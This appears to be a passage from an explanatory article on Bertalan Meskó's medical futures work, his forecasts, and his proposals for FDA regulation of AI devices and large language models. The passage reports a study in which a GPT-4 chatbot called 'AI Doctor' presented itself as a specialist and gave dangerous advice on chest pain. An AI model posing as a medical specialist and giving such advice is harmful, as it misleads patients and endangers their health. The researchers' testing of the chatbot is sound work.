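No new journal has followed so far, but the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which published the review, gave the subject a theme issue with Meskó as guest editor. In *Beyond Prediction*, Hernandez (2026) interviewed him about it for the publisher's blog. He was pleased that the submissions were practical, because doctors tend to see futures studies as philosophical. One of his examples, *Technology Integration to Support Nurses in an "Inpatient Room of the Future"*, came from an innovation laboratory at a large urban health care institution and lists medical futures studies among the laboratory's methods. The term has therefore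 spread beyond Meskó's own group, although this example appeared in an issue he edited. He told Hernandez that the term might eventually become unnecessary if every scientist learned the methods.

In July 2026 he took the argument beyond medicine in a *Nature* Comment written with Tamás Kristóf, Josip Car, Joseph Sung and Tien Yin Wong. He calls the idea "translational foresight" in his summary, *Science Needs A Better Way To Think About The Future* (2026). A team applying for a five-year grant would list the assumptions its project depends on, such as access to a dataset or stable regulation, and the signals that would show each one failing. Funders would ask for this list, and students would learn the method alongside statistics. The proposal is modest and probably his most useful, since it takes little effort and a team can check later whether its warning signals worked.

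The Comment also describes an exercise called Stump the Futurist, in which researchers try to break a claim about the future by finding its hidden assumptions. Meskó could use it on his current study of how AI may change the tasks of 22 medical specialties. He stated a conclusion before the study was finished, telling the University of Debrecen that his team wants to "demonstrate and prove that AI will not 'replace' medical professions".

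### The forecasts of 2014

Meskó now says that the aim is not to predict, but he predicted freely in his CNN article of February 2014. Some of those forecasts can now be checked against events.

His best prediction was that many laboratory methods would become available at home, and the COVID-19 pandemic made home tests common. He also picked out AliveCor's portable heart monitor, and consumer watches now record the same kind of heart trace. Scanadu's scanner, the other health gadget he put first, failed, and the company withdrew it within a few years.

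Meskó called the use of AI in medical decisions inevitable and pointed to IBM's Watson, which he said more and more institutions were using. He was right that medicine was moving toward AI, but Watson proved a poor example. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project that never reached routine use, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson Health business. Most of the AI tools that doctors have since adopted came from other companies and work differently.

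Meskó's forecast on genomes was half right. He wrote that reading a genome would become cheaper than a routine blood test and eventually free, although analysis would stay expensive. The price has fallen from roughly $1,000 to a few hundred dollars or less, which is still more than a routine blood test, and some public programmes charge participants nothing.

The boldest forecasts have not come true. One was that printed organs would "eradicate waiting lists", but surgeons cannot yet transplant a printed kidney or heart, and more than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ. Another was that the patient would be the only person in the operating room.

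Strictly speaking, none of these forecasts has failed, because Meskó gave no date or probability for any of them. He also presents himself as a certified superforecaster for Good Judgment, a company that gives the title to people whose scored predictions are unusually accurate. Those predictions have deadlines and probabilities, so the title is evidence of a real skill, but he did not use that skill in the CNN article.

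Some of his newer forecasts are easier to check. In BMJ Future Health's *10 Technologies that will vanish from healthcare by 2050*, he expects pagers, fax machines and paper records to disappear. In *What If Generative AI Turned To Be A Flop In Healthcare?* (2026), he predicts that generative AI will succeed but also considers what would happen if it failed, including a loss of public trust and outright bans in medical settings.

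## From counting approved AI devices to proposing rules for language models

Meskó's first paper on AI was a 2017 editorial about precision medicine, which tailors prevention and treatment to a patient's genes, environment and lifestyle. He argued that precision medicine cannot work without AI, because genome sequencing and wearable sensors produce more data than any doctor can read. He also warned that many companies had not yet shown in peer-reviewed research that their products worked.

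Meskó cited a contest to detect breast cancer in images of lymph nodes as evidence that doctors and AI do better together. The winning algorithm scored 92.5%, a pathologist 96.6% and the two combined 99.5%. These scores measured how reliably each ranked slides with cancer above slides without it, though Meskó called them success rates. The comparison included only one pathologist.

The editorial called for binding ethical standards across health care, development in small steps with an evaluation after each, and monitoring by independent bioethics groups. Meskó mentioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and software, only to note that it had already approved some AI products. Three years later, his work on AI centred on the FDA.

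*A short guide for medical professionals in the era of artificial intelligence* (Meskó and Görög, 2020) explained to doctors how machine learning works and how to read studies of it critically. One of its examples was a Google system in Thailand that detected diabetic eye disease with more than 90% accuracy and gave a result within ten minutes, instead of the previous wait of up to ten weeks. In real clinics, poor internet connections stopped the system from working, and it gave no result for scans below a certain quality.

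The guide also contains an early version of the policy Meskó later proposed. He and Marton Görög expected algorithms to multiply until regulators could no longer check every update. They thought regulators could instead assess companies and let them release updates without a check on every one. They called this "a viable way" to spread AI safely.

### A database of AI devices

A company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States usually needs the FDA's permission, which it can get by three routes:

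- **510(k) clearance** is for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold.
- **De novo classification** is for a new kind of device that has no such predecessor but does not carry the highest risk. Later devices can then use it as their comparison for a 510(k).
- **Premarket approval** is for the riskiest devices and requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective.

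In early 2020 it was hard to find out which of these devices used AI, because the FDA's search engine could not filter its announcements for AI terms and its monthly lists did not explain what each product did. For *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*, Benjamens, Dhunnoo and Meskó (2020) therefore searched seven medical and technology websites for announcements from January 2010 to March 2020 that used terms such as "machine learning" or "deep learning". They then looked up each device on the FDA's site and recorded its number. Whoever made an entry had the other authors review it.

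They found 64 devices, of which 55 had 510(k) clearance, eight had come through the de novo route and one had premarket approval. Thirty were for radiology and 16 for cardiology. The FDA described only 29 of the 64 as AI in its announcements. For the other 35, the team relied on companies' statements and other public sources. AliveCor, for example, said its Kardia heart monitor used AI, but the FDA did not mention AI in its announcement.

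This made the list less certain, since the team complained that companies overuse the term AI. The list also missed many devices. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 190 authorisations from 2016 to 2019 alone in the FDA's current list. Benjamens and colleagues dated the first AI device to 2012, but the FDA's list starts in 1995. The comparison is a little unfair because the FDA can search device summaries and classification codes, and it counts a new version as a separate entry. The team had also warned that its list might be incomplete, and its strongest finding was that the public record was inadequate.

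Benjamens and colleagues urged the FDA to take over their database or start its own, and in 2021 the FDA published a list. There is no evidence that the database prompted it. The FDA had already published a discussion paper on regulating AI in 2019.

The FDA's list of AI devices had 521 entries by April 2023 and 1,430 by the end of 2025, including 331 added that year. According to Lee and Youn, 1,376 of the 1,430 (96%) came through 510(k), which clears a device by comparison with an older one, while 37 came through de novo and 17 through premarket approval. Earlier reviews had found that few AI devices had been through a randomised trial.

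### The case for treating language models differently

In July 2023 Meskó turned to large language models (LLMs), AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. With Eric Topol, an American cardiologist at Scripps Research, he published *The imperative for regulatory oversight of large language models (or generative AI)*. The paper listed six ways in which LLMs differ from the medical AI that regulators already knew: their scale, the computing power they need, their range of uses, their ability to adapt answers to the user, their effect on society and the privacy risks of their training data.

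The best reason to regulate LLMs differently is their range of uses. A program that looks for wrist fractures on X-rays does only that, and a regulator can check how well it works. But a hospital might use one LLM to write discharge summaries, explain blood tests and suggest diagnoses, and good results on one of these tasks do not guarantee good results on the others.

Some of the other reasons are weak. Needing more graphics processors does not make a model more dangerous to patients. Meskó and Topol also compare chatbots, which adapt their answers, to adaptive medical algorithms, which keep learning after they go on sale. But a chatbot's underlying model normally stays the same as it responds to new text. The harder problem for a regulator is that the company may replace the model a few months later.

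The paper's account of the technology is now out of date. The newest model it covered was GPT-4, released that March, which had scored over 85% on US medical licensing questions but could still produce made-up facts and sources. In October 2026, Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

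Meskó and Topol made five recommendations to regulators:

1. Create a new regulatory category for LLMs.
2. Explain how companies and health care organisations can add LLMs to existing products and services.
3. Write rules that also cover future models able to analyze sound or video.
4. Distinguish LLMs trained on medical data from those trained for other purposes.
5. Regulate the companies that develop LLMs instead of every version of a model, as in the FDA's Pre-Cert Program.

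They did not want to stop development. In March 2023 an open letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk, had called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Meskó and Topol replied that a moratorium would not work in practice unless governments stepped in, and they agreed with the AI researcher Andrew Ng that such intervention would be anti-competitive and "awful innovation policy". But the letter had asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not pause, so the practical objection is weak on its own. Their argument depends on Ng's judgement that the harm to innovation would be too great, and they do not weigh that harm against the risks the letter described.

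### Regulating companies instead of products

The Pre-Cert Program was a poor model to choose because it had ended about ten months before the paper appeared. Meskó and Topol wrote that AI products "may also be subject to" the program, as if it were still running.

The FDA launched the Pre-Cert pilot in 2017 to test whether it could appraise a software company's quality and safety practices and then review its individual products more quickly. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes what went wrong. Only nine companies took part, because federal paperwork law requires special approval to collect the same information from ten or more. The FDA could formally use the new approach only for de novo devices, so it had few devices to test, and it could not require companies to provide additional information. The first appraisals had no fixed criteria,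 so their results were too vague to support decisions about products.

The FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law. Congress could change the law, but the FDA also found that, for moderate-risk devices as a whole, appraising the company could not replace reviewing each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity. That finding is more damaging to the fifth recommendation. The FDA still liked the idea of using company appraisals to shorten those reviews, but Meskó and Topol went further, proposing to regulate companies instead of each version of a model. A well-run company can still release an update that gives worse medical advice, and an appraisal of its management may not reveal this.

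They were right, however, that checking every use of every version separately would be very hard. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, start from the same problem and suggest monitoring each thing a model does, such as summarising or translating, across many tasks. They imagine a hospital that uses one LLM to write discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. Each type of document occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. When the hospital pools the errors, it finds that they occur when the input is too long, and one fix helps all three.

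This proposal looks more useful than company appraisal because it examines the model's output. It is still only a proposal, and the hospital is hypothetical. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring would be expensive and that very high-risk uses would need their own oversight. The proposal would complement the FDA's review before sale but could not replace it.

### Chatbots that nobody sells as medical

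Meskó and Topol wrote that a regulator has to design rules for LLMs only if developers claim a medical purpose for a model, or if someone develops or adapts it for one. They accepted that the most widely used models might meet neither condition.

That limit leaves out much of what worried Meskó and Topol. Their paper describes patients arriving at appointments with answers from ChatGPT and lists ten ways patients might use LLMs. A patient who asks a general chatbot about chest pain can receive the same bad advice as the user of a medical app, but the proposed rules would protect only the app's user. There is a reason for the limit, since device law depends on what a product is intended to do, and a regulator cannot review everything people consult about their health. But Meskó and Topol offer no other protection for patients who use general chatbots.

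Even products inside the limit can escape oversight. In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) listed 16 LLM health applications on or close to the market and found that none was approved as a medical device in the European Union or the United States. They closely examined one of them, a blood pressure app with an estimated five million downloads. It included a GPT-4 chatbot called AI Doctor, which introduced itself as a specialist.

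The team told the chatbot about a user who had shortness of breath and chest pain after a long flight. These are warning signs of a blood clot in the lungs, but it suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. In another test, it advised someone with chest pain that worsened on the stairs to make an appointment with a cardiologist, when the right advice was to seek help immediately.

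Freyer and colleagues ran only three such tests and chose the app as an extreme case, so their results do not give an error rate for health chatbots. One of them, Stephen Gilbert, holds share options in Ada Health, which makes a symptom checker and could gain from stricter rules for its competitors. Their regulatory point is still sound. AI Doctor already counted as a medical device because of its claimed purpose, but the team found no sign that authorities in either market had enforced the rules against unapproved LLM apps, so a new category would not have helped here without enforcement.

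The case also counts against the fourth recommendation. GPT-4 is a general model, and the use the developer advertised made it a medical product in this app. Intended use is therefore a better dividing line than training data.

### Giving patients a share of the decisions

Meskó and Topol hoped that LLMs would be the first medical AI that regulators would govern through patient design, Meskó and deBronkart's idea of involving patients at the highest level. In patient design, patients share the power to decide and sit on the committees that set the agenda. *Patient Design* (Meskó and deBronkart, 2022) contrasts this with "patient centricity", in which a company asks patients for their opinions and is free to ignore them.

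The difference is clear in principle, but the paper is less clear about how patients would get that power. Meskó and deBronkart describe it as "essentially having patients advise the chief executive officer", and a chief executive can ignore advice too. Their most impressive example is software that people with diabetes wrote to control their own insulin doses, but those patients succeeded by working outside the institutions rather than sharing power within them. In another example, a Dutch hospital department took patients' sensible advice on lighting and round tables, but these were not decisions at the highest level.

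Meskó and Görög had earlier given a practical reason for involving patients in AI. A start-up's program for detecting Alzheimer's disease from phone calls in Canada gave different results for people with a French accent. Meskó and Görög thought patients could have prevented this if the company had involved them early. Testing the program on a representative group of speakers would also have found the problem. The case for involving patients is stronger on questions that tests cannot settle, such as how many false alarms are acceptable in return for one early diagnosis.

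None of the five recommendations mentions patients, and Meskó and Topol do not say who would choose the patients involved or what those patients could veto. The FDA has had a committee of patient advisers on medical devices since 2017, but the committee can only advise.

### What the FDA has done since

By late 2026 the FDA had not adopted the main recommendations. AI devices still go through the same three routes, and LLMs appear to have no separate category. On its *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* page, the FDA lists the pilot as complete and repeats that a new approach would need a change in the law.

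The FDA has partly addressed the problem of frequent updates in another way. Lee and Youn note that in 2024 it introduced a framework for predetermined change control plans. A company describes which changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. This could help a company that updates an LLM inside an approved product, which is close to the second recommendation. But the FDA still reviews a particular device and its planned changes rather than simply trusting the company.

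The FDA has moved towards less oversight of software that advises doctors. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software from device regulation, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images, so a model that reads scans remains a device. It also applies only to advice for health professionals, who must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves and not rely primarily on the software.

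On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", which leaves companies considerable room for interpretation. The next day, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which Meskó and Topol had cited in 2023.

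The FDA's commissioner said the January changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the new guidance does not mention AI and that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment. Patients therefore had no formal chance to comment and no share in the decision. The changes give no new exemption to apps like AI Doctor, because those apps advise patients.

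### Doctors' jobs and human control

Meskó has long held that AI will change doctors' work without replacing them. In 2017 he wrote that doctors who use AI "might replace those who do not", and in 2020 he and Görög changed "might" to "will", stating it as a rule of thumb. In *The Real Era of the Art of Medicine Begins with Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he called AI a possible stethoscope of the 21st century. In 2026, speaking about his study of 22 specialties, he still expected that AI would not replace doctors.

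His main argument is that empathy and human contact are the core of medicine and almost impossible to program. This suggests that patients will still want doctors, but they may not need as many. Meskó and Görög accepted that automation would probably greatly affect repetitive, data-based tasks. If those tasks take up much of a specialty's working day, the profession could survive with far fewer people.

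Meskó also wants people to keep control. In his 2017 editorial he cited Germany's ethical rules for driverless cars as a model, because they always let the driver override the software, and called for fail-safe systems as AI develops. But doctors need some way of judging a recommendation to override it sensibly. He and Görög wrote in 2020 that people would probably understand no more than the theoretical basics of advanced algorithms. The US exemption for decision-support software is based on the assumption that doctors can check the basis for its recommendations. An LLM can give reasons and references for its advice, but a busy doctor may not have time to check them, and some may be invented.
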